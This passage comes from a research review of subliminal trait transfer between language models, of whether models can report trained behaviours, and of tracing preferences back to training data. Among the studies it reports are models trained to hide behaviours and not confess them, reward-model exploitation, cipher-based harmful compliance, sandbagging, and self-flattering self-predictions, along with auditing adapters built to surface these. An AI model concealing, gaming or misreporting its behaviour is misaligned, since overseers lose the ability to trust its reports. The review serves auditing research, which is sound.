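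These tests used prompts rather than training, but their results are hard to reconcile with the training results. Nief and colleagues saw almost no subliminal learning in the smaller Llama, where the vocabulary link is measurable, and a good deal in a Qwen model. Blank and colleagues did pass a liking for tigers to that Llama through paraphrased text. Still, if entangled tokens explained subliminal learning, one would expect more of it in the Llama than in the Qwen model. Schrodi and colleagues found more direct evidence against the explanation when they left the entangled tokens out of the training data and the students still acquired the preference.

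Schrodi and colleagues instead point to divergence tokens, the few digits in a list that a cat-loving teacher and an owl-loving teacher would write differently. At most positions the two would write the same digit, so a student can't learn from it which teacher wrote the list. When Schrodi and colleagues excluded the divergence tokens from training, the effect mostly disappeared. Some batches of lists may contain more of these tokens than others, which could also be why Nief and colleagues found that results varied more with the batch than with the random choices made in training. But knowing which digits matter doesn't explain why learning them should make a model favour cats.

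Blank and colleagues offer an answer to that. As a language model processes text, each layer reads and adds to a running list of numbers called the residual stream. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers added to the stream to shift the model's behaviour. The researchers made one by running the teacher with the instruction about cats and with a neutral instruction, then taking the average difference in the stream. When they removed this difference while the teacher was writing its lists, the lists no longer passed on the preference. When they replaced the instruction with this difference, added to the stream, the lists did pass it on.

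The student ends up with a vector similar to the teacher's. Adding the student's vector to the untrained model made it favour cats, and cancelling it in the student removed more than half of the effect. A list of digits can teach such a vector because the vector changes not only what the model says about cats but also the probabilities it assigns to digits, in a way peculiar to that model. Filtering out words leaves those shifts in the lists. Adding the teacher's vector at a single position made the teacher's lists easier for the untrained model to predict, closing about 32 per cent of the gap to a model given the instruction. A student can therefore reduce its error on digits by learning the vector, which also gives it the preference for cats.

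This explanation covers the prompted teacher, which the derivation leaves out. The prompt changes the teacher's internal activity without changing its weights, and training changes the student's weights until they produce a similar change in activity with no prompt about cats. The explanation also predicts which preferences will pass to the student. The more strongly an animal's vector steered the untrained model, the more often students acquired a preference for that animal, with a correlation of 0.75 over 16 animals in Qwen. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect on the untrained model, and students learned none of those preferences. Students also learned random vectors, which correspond to no nameable preference, from a teacher steered with them.

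*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) reports much the same result in a newer Qwen model that also handles images. The average change in the students' internal activity pointed in roughly the same direction as the change caused by the teacher's instruction (a cosine of 0.63, where 1 would be the same direction) and went about a quarter as far. Some of that similarity was common to all the teachers, but with the common part subtracted, every student was still closest to its own teacher among the three in its category.

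In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) compared the competing explanations. For 30 traits at a time, they measured how much each teacher's data raised the probability of each possible answer, then checked which measurements made before training would have predicted the pattern. Across twelve settings, the effect of the teacher's steering vector correlated with the transfer at between 0.35 and 0.81, while two measures based on entangled tokens correlated at between −0.13 and 0.44. The steering account clearly predicted the transfer better, although the token measures use only the first item in each list and so may miss something about the order of the numbers.

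Their work also shows that the student doesn't always pick up the teacher's exact preference. A teacher whose favourite colour was emerald could raise the student's probability of answering "green" by more than its probability of answering "emerald". In 678 of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own, and in 508 of those, an answer from the same group did, such as another colour of similar hue. Nief and colleagues also noticed, though less systematically, that students of wolf-loving teachers often name the wolverine.

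In Qwen, the student's steering vector alone doesn't fully reproduce the liking for cats, and the steering explanation doesn't extend to the digit-recognising network. When Blank and colleagues let a student of that kind learn only constant additions to its activity, the nearest thing to a steering vector, it did no better than chance. The derivation and the steering account thus each have their best evidence in a different kind of model, and "subliminal learning" may refer to two mechanisms.

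### How fragile the effect is

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning in language models is an artefact of LoRA. The effect disappeared under full fine-tuning, and with LoRA it rose and then fell as the rank increased. The untrained model named the cat in 9.5 per cent of answers, while students did so in 18.6 per cent at rank 4, 39.0 per cent at rank 8, 10.6 per cent at rank 64 and 1.4 per cent at rank 128. The preference for eagles peaked at a much higher rank than the preference for cats, and a preference for dolphins did not transfer at any rank.

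The curve may arise because a very small addition can't capture the teacher's digit patterns, while a large one can capture them directly, without learning the preference for cats. For an addition of intermediate size, learning the preference may be the easiest way to reproduce the patterns. Nief and colleagues suggest a similar explanation but leave open why some training runs produce the preference and others don't.

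Blank and colleagues also failed to get the effect with full fine-tuning, in three models. But "artefact" may be too strong a word. Amjith and colleagues fully fine-tuned two students on lists from a cat-loving teacher, then used them as the part of an image generator that processes the prompt. Given the prompt "My favorite animal.", the generator drew cats 21.4 percentage points more often than with the original model, compared with 9.9 points for students trained with LoRA. They also measured the probability of the teacher's trait, rather than the share of sampled answers that name it, and found that this probability declined only slightly as LoRA rank rose to 256. These results don't refute those of Nief and colleagues, because they come from a different model and ten times as much data, but they suggest that counting favourite animals can miss a change that other measures detect.

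The most reliable demonstrations don't help settle whether LoRA is responsible. Cloud and colleagues obtained them through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains its models. The results fit the claim if the service uses LoRA, but contradict it if the service changes all the weights.

The wording of the system prompt matters at least as much as the rank. Nief and colleagues trained students on lists from a teacher that preferred wolves, under one of three conditions: Qwen's default system prompt, which introduces the model as Qwen; the same prompt with ChatGPT and OpenAI in place of Qwen and Alibaba Cloud; or no system prompt. They then tested each student under all three conditions. The untrained model's figure was 8.9 per cent.

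| Prompt in training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with empty prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| Empty | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| ChatGPT | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

*Share of answers naming the wolf, for students trained at rank 32, from Nief and colleagues.*

The wolf appears in half of the answers from the student trained with the Qwen prompt when that prompt is present, and in 12.9 per cent when the prompt is empty. The second figure is probably the model's usual rate without a system prompt, because the student trained with the ChatGPT prompt scores 13.0 per cent in the same test. If so, none of the preference remains without the Qwen prompt, even though 12.9 is above 8.9.

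The text that brings out the preference can be nonsense. With a prompt of a few meaningless lines about ceiling fans and carburettors, one set of students' liking for eagles reached 46.2 per cent. Calling the model Claude strengthened the liking for wolves but nearly eliminated the liking for cats. With an empty prompt, training and testing share only the formatting that marks where each message begins and ends. When a preference still passed, switching off the LoRA addition at those markers removed it, which shows that the preference depended on them.

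This seems to conflict with the idea that the student has simply learned to add a vector for its animal, since a change of prompt shouldn't remove a vector that is always there. Nief and colleagues copied internal activity from a student with a preference into the original model, which was running with a different prompt, and the preference appeared there too. It appeared at many places in the text, not only where the student would have produced the signal itself. The student may therefore add the vector only when the prompt has the familiar wording, and the vector then determines which animal the model favours.

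### Cats as a topic and cats as a favourite

Almost every result so far comes from asking for a favourite and counting the answers. A model that was merely more likely to mention cats might do well on this test without any tendency to favour them. When Blank and colleagues steered models too strongly, the models named the animal even when asked for their *least* favourite, so the researchers added such questions to their tests. They also say that a student with a liking for cats never names the cat as its least favourite animal, which counts against a mere fixation on the topic.

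Those teachers were all instructed to love something. Testing whether the love itself is passed on requires a teacher that hates the same thing. Amjith and colleagues made teachers that loved, hated or only thought about owls or the colour crimson, and others that loved or hated cats. In text, students of the cat-loving teacher named a cat as an animal they loved in 42 per cent of answers, compared with 39 per cent for students of the cat-hating teacher and 8 per cent for the original model.

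When asked which animal they hated, students of the cat-loving teacher never named a cat. The three students of the cat-hating teacher named a cat in 20 per cent of answers on average, but one did so in 60 per cent of its answers and the other two in fewer than 1 per cent. More students would be needed to tell whether the hatred passed to the first student or its result was a fluke.

The teacher's attitude made a large difference for crimson and some difference for owls, but hardly any to whether students said they loved cats. Students of the crimson-loving teacher named crimson as their favourite colour in 65 per cent of answers, compared with 3 per cent for students of the crimson-hating teacher. For owls the figures were 9 and 0 per cent. Even students of teachers that hated owls or crimson were roughly 5 to 40 times as likely as the original model to name the hated thing as their favourite,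 though the answer remained rare because it had started out so improbable.

Perhaps training makes all these students more likely to mention the topic, and the model's existing associations determine whether they name it as loved or hated. The original model already named the cat as a loved animal fairly often and never as a hated one, so a student with a stronger tendency to mention cats would do so mainly when asked about love. This guess doesn't by itself explain why crimson-loving and crimson-hating teachers produced such different students. In that case, some of the sentiment must have passed from teacher to student.

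The image results are the clearest case of students picking up a teacher's topic without its attitude. Amjith and colleagues used the cat students to read prompts for the image generator, four about a loved animal and four about a hated one, such as "The animal I hate the most." Students of the cat-loving teacher raised the share of cat pictures by 16.5 percentage points on the prompts about love and by 25.2 points on the prompts about hate. Students of the cat-hating teacher raised it by 7.8 and 15.1 points. A student that had learned to love cats, in any ordinary sense, should not produce more cat pictures when asked for the most hated animal.

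The results from teachers told to hate an animal or colour call for caution for two reasons. These teachers were also told to think about it all the time, just as the loving teachers were, so their instruction was bound to transmit the topic and may have weakened the contrast. A fairer test would use a teacher told to hate cats but not to dwell on them. The hatred may also reach the student without affecting its answers, since Amjith and colleagues found traces of it when they examined the changed weights directly.

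### Setting the students beside the patients

A patient with Korsakoff's syndrome who prefers the "good guy" has kept an evaluation but lost the information behind it. Some of the student models show nearly the opposite pattern. After training on a cat-hating teacher's lists, a student brings up cats far more often, but in most cases it has not picked up the teacher's attitude towards them. The first mark of the patients' preferences was a judgement of good or bad that outlasts the information supporting it. A student that has picked up only the topic lacks this mark because it inherited no judgement.

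The crimson result comes closer, because the teacher's attitude made a difference. But in the photograph experiment, the patients liked one man and thought less of the other, so the biographies had produced opposite evaluations. The crimson result doesn't show this, since a student that rarely calls crimson its favourite colour may not dislike it. To show dislike, the student would have to avoid crimson when offered it, or name it when asked what it hates, more reliably than a student whose teacher only thought about crimson. Until someone shows that, the safest description of most of these students is that they have a trained tendency to produce a topic, which counts as favouring it when the question is about favourites.

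The second mark was that the preference appears when its object is shown again, as the men's faces were. When the model is asked for its favourite animal, it isn't shown any animals. This is like asking a patient which men he likes without showing him photographs, which he could hardly answer if he remembered neither man. A closer match would be to offer the model a cat and a dog in many different contexts and see which it chooses.

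Amjith and colleagues did show their students the objects, though for another purpose. They asked the students to identify pictures in series where, for instance, a photograph of a cat gradually faded into one of an owl. Of 30 students, 26 named their own animal or colour earlier in the series than students with other traits did. Their training had evidently changed how they responded to the object. But recognising something quickly isn't the same as liking it, since people are also quick to spot things they fear.

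Text unrelated to animals may trigger the student's preference. One student's preference for wolves depended on a sentence introducing the model as Qwen, and other students responded to nonsense about ceiling fans or to the formatting around a message. These cues matter only because they were present during training. The patients would be in the same position if they had preferred the good guy only in the room where they heard the biographies.

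This report defines a preference as a stable tendency, but a liking for wolves that falls from 50.4 to 12.9 per cent when someone deletes the default prompt is stable only within one setting. Developers often run a model with the same default prompt throughout, so a user would see a steady preference and have no reason to suspect that it depended on that prompt. A test of a trained preference should therefore vary the surrounding text as well as the question. Otherwise, researchers may attribute to the model's view of wolves an effect that occurs only when wolves are paired with a particular prompt.

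## Tests of whether models can report what they were trained to do

A model that answers "cat" when asked for its favourite animal has shown a preference, but it may be unable to describe how it behaves. To test for that ability, researchers train a model to make a certain kind of choice without ever showing it a description of the choice, then ask it about itself. Betley and colleagues did this in 2025 and called the ability behavioural self-awareness. It is a form of disposition knowledge, and how much of it a model appears to have depends heavily on the question.

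### What do you prefer?

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, reproduced three of Betley and colleagues' settings with open models. They trained one model to gamble, for instance by choosing a 50 per cent chance of a large reward over a smaller, certain one. They trained another to write insecure code. Others learned a word game in which the model steers a conversation until the other player says a secret word, "ring" or "spring", without saying the word or revealing its aim.

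When asked about itself, the gambling model gave answers that fitted its training every time, a score of 1.00. The model that wrote insecure code scored 0.85, and the word-game models scored 0.66 for "ring" and 0.56 for "spring". The researchers trained these models with a rank-1 LoRA adapter at a single layer, which has very little capacity. A rank-32 adapter across all layers did about as well on the first two tasks and better on the word game (0.72 and 0.68). The single-layer scores are slightly inflated because they come from whichever layer worked best for each task.

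The questions also gave the models a lot of help. One begins, "We have fine-tuned you to behave in a particular way", adds that this concerns choices between two lotteries, and asks the model what that way is. The model only has to say whether it was trained towards risk or caution, and it could guess that researchers would be more likely to train for recklessness. Another question offers a plain choice between risk and safety. In the word game, one question lists ten words, including "ring", and another states that the user has said "ring" and asks how the model feels.

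Bozoukov and colleagues give no score for the models before fine-tuning, so it is hard to know how well a model could score by guessing. Another of their experiments gives a rough idea. When they added a steering vector for gambling to a model and asked it about its code, 18 to 22 per cent of the answers counted as self-aware. When they added a vector for insecure code and asked about risk, the figure was 10 or 11 per cent. The high scores therefore probably reflect what the models learned.

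The right steering vector recovers most of the effect without adding a LoRA. One kind of vector, adjusted until the model produced the completions in the training set, scored 1.00 for gambling, 0.87 for insecure code, and 0.66 and 0.61 for the two words. So a vector fitted to the trained behaviour also produced the self-descriptions, which bears on whether models keep behaviour and self-description in separate systems.

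A less impressive explanation is that the vector may make the idea of risk more active, so that the model takes the gamble and also picks "risk" when offered "risk or safety". It would then resemble the students that brought up cats whether the question was about love or hate. The word game is harder to explain this way, because a successful player never writes the secret word. But its training conversations kept turning towards rings, so that topic may also have become more active. A useful check would be to ask the gambling model the same question about chatbots in general. If it picked "risk" for them too, its answer about itself would be much less interesting.

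### What will you do?

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) built a large study around this check, using models with no specially implanted behaviour. They ran nine evaluations on twelve models from six companies, counting three models twice because they tested them with and without step-by-step reasoning. The evaluations covered behaviours such as lying under pressure, demographic bias and misuse of tools.

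Each evaluation divides a behaviour into conditions. In the sycophancy evaluation, for example, each condition is an academic subject, and the researchers measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer in that subject when the user pushed back. They asked the model to predict its rate for each condition and calculated the correlation between the predicted and measured rates. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions rose and fell exactly in line with the behaviour, and a correlation of 0 would mean that they did not track it.

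When models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions about themselves had an average correlation of +0.04 with what they did. Showing them the exact test items raised this to +0.24. When they saw the same items but were asked about "capable AI agents in general", their answers correlated with each model's behaviour at +0.28. The difference between +0.24 and +0.28 is small enough to be chance, so asking about the model itself brought no detectable benefit. Averaging the *other* models' predictions about themselves gave a correlation of +0.35 with the model's behaviour, higher than its own predictions did.

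Blandfort and Pawar also compared each model's predictions with every model's behaviour. The predictions correlated at +0.27 with the behaviour of the model that made them and at +0.25 with the behaviour of the other models. The gap should be much larger if models had special access to their own tendencies. Giving the models a record of their past behaviour raised the correlation to +0.19, but an outside model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached +0.28 with the same records, so the useful information was in the records and available to any reader.

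The one clear effect of asking models about themselves was that their answers became more flattering. On evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models estimated their own rates to be about 15 percentage points lower than those of AI agents in general. Larger models were no more accurate about themselves than smaller ones, although the uncertainty is too wide to rule out a modest improvement.

These results don't necessarily contradict the gambling model's perfect score, because the two studies measured different things. Correlation measures whether a model's predictions match where it behaves worse, and ignores whether they are right about the overall level. Llama 3.3 70B, for instance, predicted that it would never give in to pushback in any subject. A constant prediction can't correlate with anything, so Blandfort and Pawar score it as zero, and would do so even if it were nearly right.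 The gambling model had only one strong tendency to report, and "risk" described it adequately.

People might also do badly on a test like this. Someone who knows he distrusts a man may have little idea how his distrust would vary across forty situations. The study is still a good reason to be careful with self-descriptions, because it shows that a statement can match a model's behaviour without being based on anything particular to that model. Bozoukov and colleagues can't rule this out because their questions include no comparison with AI models in general, but the low scores with the wrong vector make it less likely for an implanted behaviour.

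Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) reported an earlier, more optimistic result in *Looking Inward*. They trained models to predict features of their own hypothetical answers, and these models outperformed other models trained on the same data. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed too. Blandfort and Pawar similarly fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models became better at the predictions they had practised, but the improvement did not carry over broadly to other behaviours. The training also changed the models' behaviour, so the new predictions were partly about an earlier version of the model.

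Blandfort and Pawar suggest a reason for the difference. A model has to compute its answer to a prompt, so training can teach it to report something about that computation. But no single run of the model computes how often it gives in to pushback across a whole subject. If this is right, models may resemble the patients who could perhaps tell which person they liked only while looking at his photograph.

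### What were you trained to avoid?

A trained preference can also be a tendency to avoid something. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to leave garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar out of its recipes. One version learned by imitating recipes without these ingredients. To make them, the original model wrote recipes for 900 dishes, and a program replaced every banned ingredient with a fixed substitute, such as maple syrup for sugar. Another version learned from rewards, which were higher when a recipe left out more of the five ingredients. Neither version's training included a statement of the ban.

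Agarwal then asked four questions about each of 100 new dishes.

| Question, and what the score counts | Original model | Imitation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would you use? (answers with none of the five) | 4.0% | 89.7% | 91.7% |
| What would a professional chef use? (answers with at least one) | 93.0% | 35.7% | 13.7% |
| What would a chef use that you would avoid? (number named, out of five) | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
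| You have been trained to avoid some ingredients. Which? (answers with at least one) | 65.0% | 19.0% | 18.7% |

*Average scores from Agarwal, with the questions shortened.*

The drop from 0.48 to 0.16 doesn't show that training destroyed any knowledge of a constraint. The original model had no ban to describe, so its 0.48 can't be a measure of self-knowledge. It presumably named garlic and butter because many dishes contain them. This is clearer from the last question, which falsely told the model that it had been trained to avoid certain ingredients. It named at least one of the five in 65 per cent of its answers. It is still striking that the trained models, which nearly always avoided the five ingredients, could hardly name any of them.

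The trained models mostly stopped mentioning the ingredients even when describing what a chef would cook, so they seem to have learned to avoid the words in general. That would make the ban harder to report, because a model has to write words like "garlic" to report it. Agarwal tried to prevent this with a version that was rewarded for omitting the ingredients when speaking for itself and for including them when describing a chef. That version included them almost everywhere, and only about 3 per cent of its answers omitted all five. Yet it named 0.76 of the ingredients it supposedly avoided, more than any other version.

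If the least compliant model does best on a test, the test mostly measures how readily a model writes certain words. Multiple-choice questions answered with a letter would be fairer, because the model could identify garlic without writing the word. The word-game models show that a model trained not to say a word may still be able to name it later. However, their training centered every conversation on the forbidden word, while Agarwal's only taught the model to leave the ingredients out.

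Agarwal also added 20 questions to the imitation data, each with an answer that listed all five ingredients. The average number of ingredients named stayed at 0.16, but when the model was told about the training, the share of answers naming at least one was 43 per cent, up from 19 per cent before the questions were added. So a model trained on the correct answer still did not reliably give it when the question took a different form.

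Agarwal nevertheless concludes that the model can use information about its constraint and fails only at listing it on request. The evidence is that the model's statements about which ingredients it would personally use in a dish were 87.8 per cent accurate in predicting whether each of the five would appear in its recipe. Someone who knew how often the model omits each ingredient could always guess the more common outcome and be right for 81, 73, 94, 72 and 67 per cent of dishes for the five ingredients in turn, or 77.4 per cent on average. The model did about ten percentage points better.

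But these figures are hard to reconcile with the rest of the study. Garlic was missing from only 19 per cent of the recipes in this comparison, so at most 19 per cent could have been free of all five ingredients. When Agarwal asked the two trained models for ordinary recipes, more than 90 per cent were free of all five. The 87.8 per cent figure therefore seems to come from a model that wasn't following the ban, perhaps the original one. If so, it is almost no evidence of whether a model that follows a ban knows about it. In any case, listing a dish's ingredients is very close to writing the recipe, so agreement between the two is weak evidence of self-knowledge.

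The study is also limited because it used one small model, one wording for each question, and a program that searched answers for ingredient names, which might count butternut squash as butter. It supports the conclusion that a model can follow a rule and fail to state it, but does not establish that the model knows the rule in some other way.

### Training a model to report

A model may have information about its behaviour but fail to report it when asked, because it has never learned to use that information to describe itself. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to teach this skill. They fine-tuned hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a chosen behaviour, such as playing down the risk of fire or bringing up tidal pools in any context. They then trained a single LoRA adapter that, when attached to any of these copies, makes it describe its own behaviour.

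If $M$ is the original model, $\Delta_i$ the change that gave copy $i$ its behaviour and $A$ the adapter, training makes this quantity as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}(A) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_{M \oplus \Delta_i \oplus A}(y \mid x)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a general question, such as whether the model does anything unusual, $y$ is a correct description of behaviour $i$, and $\oplus$ means attaching a LoRA addition. The average is over all copies and questions. Only $A$ changes during this training. Since $A$ is the same for every copy but the right answer differs, $A$ has to extract the answer from $\Delta_i$ rather than store it. But $A$ can also learn what sort of behaviour is usually the right answer, so it can give a plausible report even when it extracts nothing from $\Delta_i$. A second round of training therefore favoured accurate reports over false ones.

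Shenoy and colleagues tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviours and were further trained not to confess them. An AI investigator could question each model and make ten guesses. It found the behaviour 59 per cent of the time with the adapter, compared with 53 per cent with the next best tool. The adapter seems to need little capacity. In a smaller model, adding one fixed vector at one layer more than doubled the rate of correct reports, so the researchers think the adapter brings out information that the model already has.

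Even with the adapter, models did not report everything they had learned. One test model had learned dozens of odd habits that exploit flaws in a reward model, the program that scores a model's answers during training. It reported 16 of 52 habits with the adapter and 2 without it, but it never stated the aim behind them all, which was to get high scores. Nine other models had learned to answer harmful requests written in a cipher. With the adapter, seven reported that they would answer harmful requests, but none mentioned the cipher. Shenoy and colleagues point out that the ciphers' names had appeared only in the users' messages, which the models never learned to write. If that is the explanation, a model could learn a behaviour from its data but miss an obvious feature of that data.

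The adapter's main weakness is false reports. When Shenoy and colleagues attached it to models that lacked the behaviours it had learned to report, the models often described those behaviours anyway, especially the original Llama. Two models that deliberately performed below their ability reported something of the kind in 33.0 per cent of answers, but other models without this habit did so in 15.8 per cent.

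Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, took a different approach, which they call SAR (short for Stabilized Adapter for self-Report). They build a new adapter for each model from that model's own fine-tuning data. First they run the model on up to 500 of its fine-tuning prompts, $P_i$, and on the same number of ordinary prompts, $N_i$. They record its internal activity $h_\ell$ at several layers $\ell$ just before it would start to answer. The average difference gives a direction for the learned behaviour:

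$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[h_\ell(P_i) - h_\ell(N_i)\right]$$

Next, they train the adapter to keep the model's activity partly aligned with $v_\ell$ while it answers general questions about itself. On its own, this can make the model perform the behaviour instead of reporting it, for example by replying in French when it should say that it replies in French. The training therefore also penalises drifting too far from the model's typical activity when it describes something in plain English.

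Kutsyk and Zieliński compared the two methods on eight models, seven with a hidden behaviour and one without. They asked each model 100 questions, five times each, and counted a question as a hit if any of the five answers described the target behaviour. For the model without a hidden behaviour, the target was a harmless tendency to give thorough answers. SAR's average hit rate was 0.66 and the introspection adapter's was 0.39. With SAR, 29 per cent of answers described a behaviour other than the target, compared with 59 per cent with the introspection adapter.

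The introspection adapter was also unpredictable. It scored 1.00 with a model that inserted French phrases into its answers and 0.00 with a model that switched to French altogether. In the second case, at least 99 per cent of the answers described some other behaviour. Allowing five attempts makes both methods look better than they are. If each answer independently had a one in five chance of being right, the hit rate would be $1 - 0.8^5$, about 0.67. Someone who didn't already know the behaviour would still have to work out which answers to believe.

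It is also hard to treat a SAR report as something the model knows, because SAR reintroduces the fine-tuning data from outside. This is a bit like giving a patient the two biographies to reread before asking which man he distrusts. Kutsyk and Zieliński checked whether the adapter was merely repeating the data by building adapters for one model at five stages of its training. The hit rate was at most 0.08 in the two early stages, before the model had properly learned to switch to French, and above 0.50 in the three later stages. The same data were available every time, so the reports evidently depend on what the model has learned.

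Some of the reports also went beyond the training examples. A model trained only to give wrong answers to trivia questions came to give false answers more widely, and an automated judge classified 420 of its 500 SAR answers as describing this general tendency. That number is probably much too high, because independent raters accepted only about 30 per cent of the answers the judge had put in this category across three such models. Even accurate reports of the tendency describe what the model does, without identifying the training on trivia questions as the cause.

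### Where did this come from?

Researchers studying subliminal learning don't ask student models how they acquired their preferences either. Blank and colleagues and Zhao and Zhong ask only for the models' favourites. No published experiment appears to have put this question to a model and checked the answer against the data that produced the preference. Whether models have source knowledge is therefore largely untested.

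Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) come closest to testing whether models can report what they were trained to do, in a small part of *It's Just a Small Weapon*. They trained models to prefer six cheeses common in America, such as Colby, to six European ones, such as Stilton. The training began with invented documents about the model's "constitution", a set of rules for its character. In one version, the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, while in another the model was to prefer American cheeses because this helped America. When asked why they had chosen a cheese, models trained on the first version cited their constitution, and those trained on the second cited benefits to America.

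Both models acquired the same taste in cheese through the same stages of training, but they explained it differently because they had been trained on different explanations. The version about America included instructions on how to answer when somebody asks why. The answer that cites a constitution is roughly true and sounds like knowledge of where the preference came from, but the training material had supplied that reason along with the preference. A model can therefore state a source named in its training text without remembering how the preference began, just as a person can repeat what his parents told him about his early childhood without remembering it.

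An easier version of the source question concerns influences that are still visible in the prompt, such as an answer that a user suggests to a factual question. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) reports that when such a suggestion changed the reply, nine of eleven leading models acknowledged it in only 1 to 31 per cent of cases. Training a model to acknowledge the influence in its reasoning raised its accuracy there to 0.74, but accuracy in its final answers stayed at 0.50, the level expected from guessing. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) describes a GPT model whose choice of a partner depended on gender, though its explanation didn't mention gender. These failures are a reason to doubt that models can identify a file of number lists they were trained on weeks earlier, but the two tasks differ too much for them to settle the question.

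A fair test of whether a model can report the origin of a preference has to use a preference whose origin the researchers know. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) finds that models have strong and stable preferences about which tasks to spend their time on, and that developers don't seem to have trained all of them on purpose. One is an aversion to tedious work, and another is an unexplained dislike of tasks to do with real estate and retail. If a model explained where these preferences came from, no one could check whether it was right.

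Giving a plausible origin is not enough, either. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, traced models' familiar denials of consciousness to the example dialogues used in fine-tuning, since the wording was almost absent from the much larger body of pre-training text. The models' statements about themselves still changed with the framing of the question and showed no sign of depending on their internal state. People can sort their memories by origin, an ability psychologists call source monitoring. It includes telling apart what one perceived, inferred or imagined (*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models*, 2026). To do the same, a model would have to distinguish what it learned in pre-training, what it learned in fine-tuning, what is in the prompt and what it has just made up.

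Researchers could test whether models can report the source of a trained preference by using pairs of student models. One student would train on number lists from a teacher model instructed to love cats and on computer code from a teacher without that instruction. The other would train on code from the cat-loving teacher and number lists from the ordinary one. If the training worked, both students would favour cats. The researchers would then ask each student whether the numbers or the code had given it this preference. If both answered "numbers" only because they had seen many number lists, one would be right and the other wrong. Accuracy above half over many pairs would therefore be evidence that the students can identify the source.

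The third mark of the patients' preferences was that patients could state them but not their basis. Bozoukov and colleagues' models could state a trained tendency, at least in answer to leading questions, which is arguably better evidence of disposition knowledge than a patient's choice between two photographs. But while researchers found that the patients couldn't recall the biographies by asking them, it is still mostly an assumption that models can't state the basis of their trained tendencies.

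Even a clear failure would differ from the patients', because the patients had understood the biographies when they heard them, whereas a student that can't name its number lists may never have been able to. To find something closer to forgetting, researchers could take the model that cites its constitution when asked about cheese and continue training it on unrelated text. If it stopped citing the constitution but still chose Colby, it would have kept the preference and lost the source it once gave for it.

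## Finding the training source from outside the model

When asking a model doesn't reveal where a preference came from, someone may still be able to find out by examining its weights, searching its training data or consulting its developer's records. The weights may not identify the source, even though fine-tuning changed them, because two different training examples can change a weight in exactly the same way.

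### Different examples, same weight

A model with a single weight $w$ is enough to show how this happens. It multiplies its input $x$ by $w$ to predict a target $y$, and its loss on an example is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(wx - y)^2$$

The gradient of this loss is $(wx - y)x$. If $w$ starts at 0, the gradient is $-xy$, and one training step with a learning rate of 0.1 gives

$$w = 0.1\,xy$$

Training once on $x = 1$, $y = 2$ gives $w = 0.2$. Training once on $x = 2$, $y = 1$ gives the same weight, although the target is double the input in the first example and half the input in the second. Anyone who knows the starting weight, the final weight and the learning rate can work out that $xy$ was 2, but they can't learn anything more about the example from the model.

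Longer training removes this ambiguity but creates another. Repeating the example $x = 1$, $y = 2$ moves the weight towards 2, while repeating $x = 2$, $y = 1$ moves it towards 0.5, so we can now tell them apart by the weight. But repeating $x = 2$, $y = 4$ also moves the weight towards 2, just as the first example does.

Extra weights preserve more information about the training data. Suppose the model has two inputs with a weight for each, both weights starting at 0. One step on the inputs $(1, 0)$ with a target of 2 gives the weights $(0.2, 0)$, and one step on $(0, 1)$ with the same target gives $(0, 0.2)$. We can tell from these weights which input was active. However, training on both examples in turn gives $(0.2, 0.2)$, and so does training once on $(1, 1)$ with a target of 2. Adding examples can therefore make the source ambiguous again.

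Large language models have billions of weights and can retain so much that they sometimes memorise passages of training text word for word. A long passage that a model reproduces exactly is much better evidence of its source than the number 0.2, because training data without that passage would almost never have led to the same words.

A student doesn't store its number lists, although it has room for them. Ten thousand lists of ten three-digit numbers contain about a million bits of information, and the pair of small LoRA matrices described earlier for GPT-3 could hold about three million, at 16 bits per entry. The teacher picked its digits partly at random, so a student can do well by learning how probable each digit is, without learning any particular list. Many different sets of lists would teach it much the same thing.

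### Reading the preference in the weights

It is easier to find out what a model learned in training than which data it came from. To identify what a student model learned, Amjith and colleagues use their weight lens, which looks for words that the student's LoRA addition promotes.

They begin by finding a direction for each candidate word inside the original model. They run the model on four short phrases that end in the word, such as "This is a cat", average the residual stream at that point, and subtract the average for the other candidates. Scaling the result to length 1 gives $\hat\tau_w$. The word's score is

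$$s(w) = \sum_m \lVert \hat\tau_w^\top \Delta W_m \rVert^2$$

Here $\Delta W_m$ is what fine-tuning added to one of the matrices that write to the residual stream, and the sum covers these matrices in nine of the later layers. A high score means the addition can push the stream strongly in the word's direction. The calculation needs the original model and the LoRA addition, but no training data or answers from the student.

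Amjith and colleagues scored 12,688 English words for each of 30 students trained on number lists. The teacher's favourite animal or colour came first for 24 students and in the top ten for all 30. For the other six, a closely related word ranked higher, with "kitten" ahead of "cat" for the five students whose teacher favoured cats and "turquoise" ahead of "teal" for the sixth.

The students' own answers were a less reliable guide to the teacher's favourite than their weights. When Amjith and colleagues ranked 30 possible answers by how much training had raised each one's probability, the teacher's favourite came first for only 5 of the 30 students. For students of the eagle-loving teacher, for example, "hawk" gained more than "eagle". Comparing each student with others trained on a different animal or colour raised the count to 17, compared with 25 for the weight lens on the same 30 answers.

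Some word always ranks first, even if the teacher had no preference, so the researchers also trained ten comparison students on lists from a teacher without a system prompt. Measured against the typical scores of these ten, every ordinary student's highest score was above that of any comparison student. An investigator with only one suspicious model and no comparison group would be less sure of the result.

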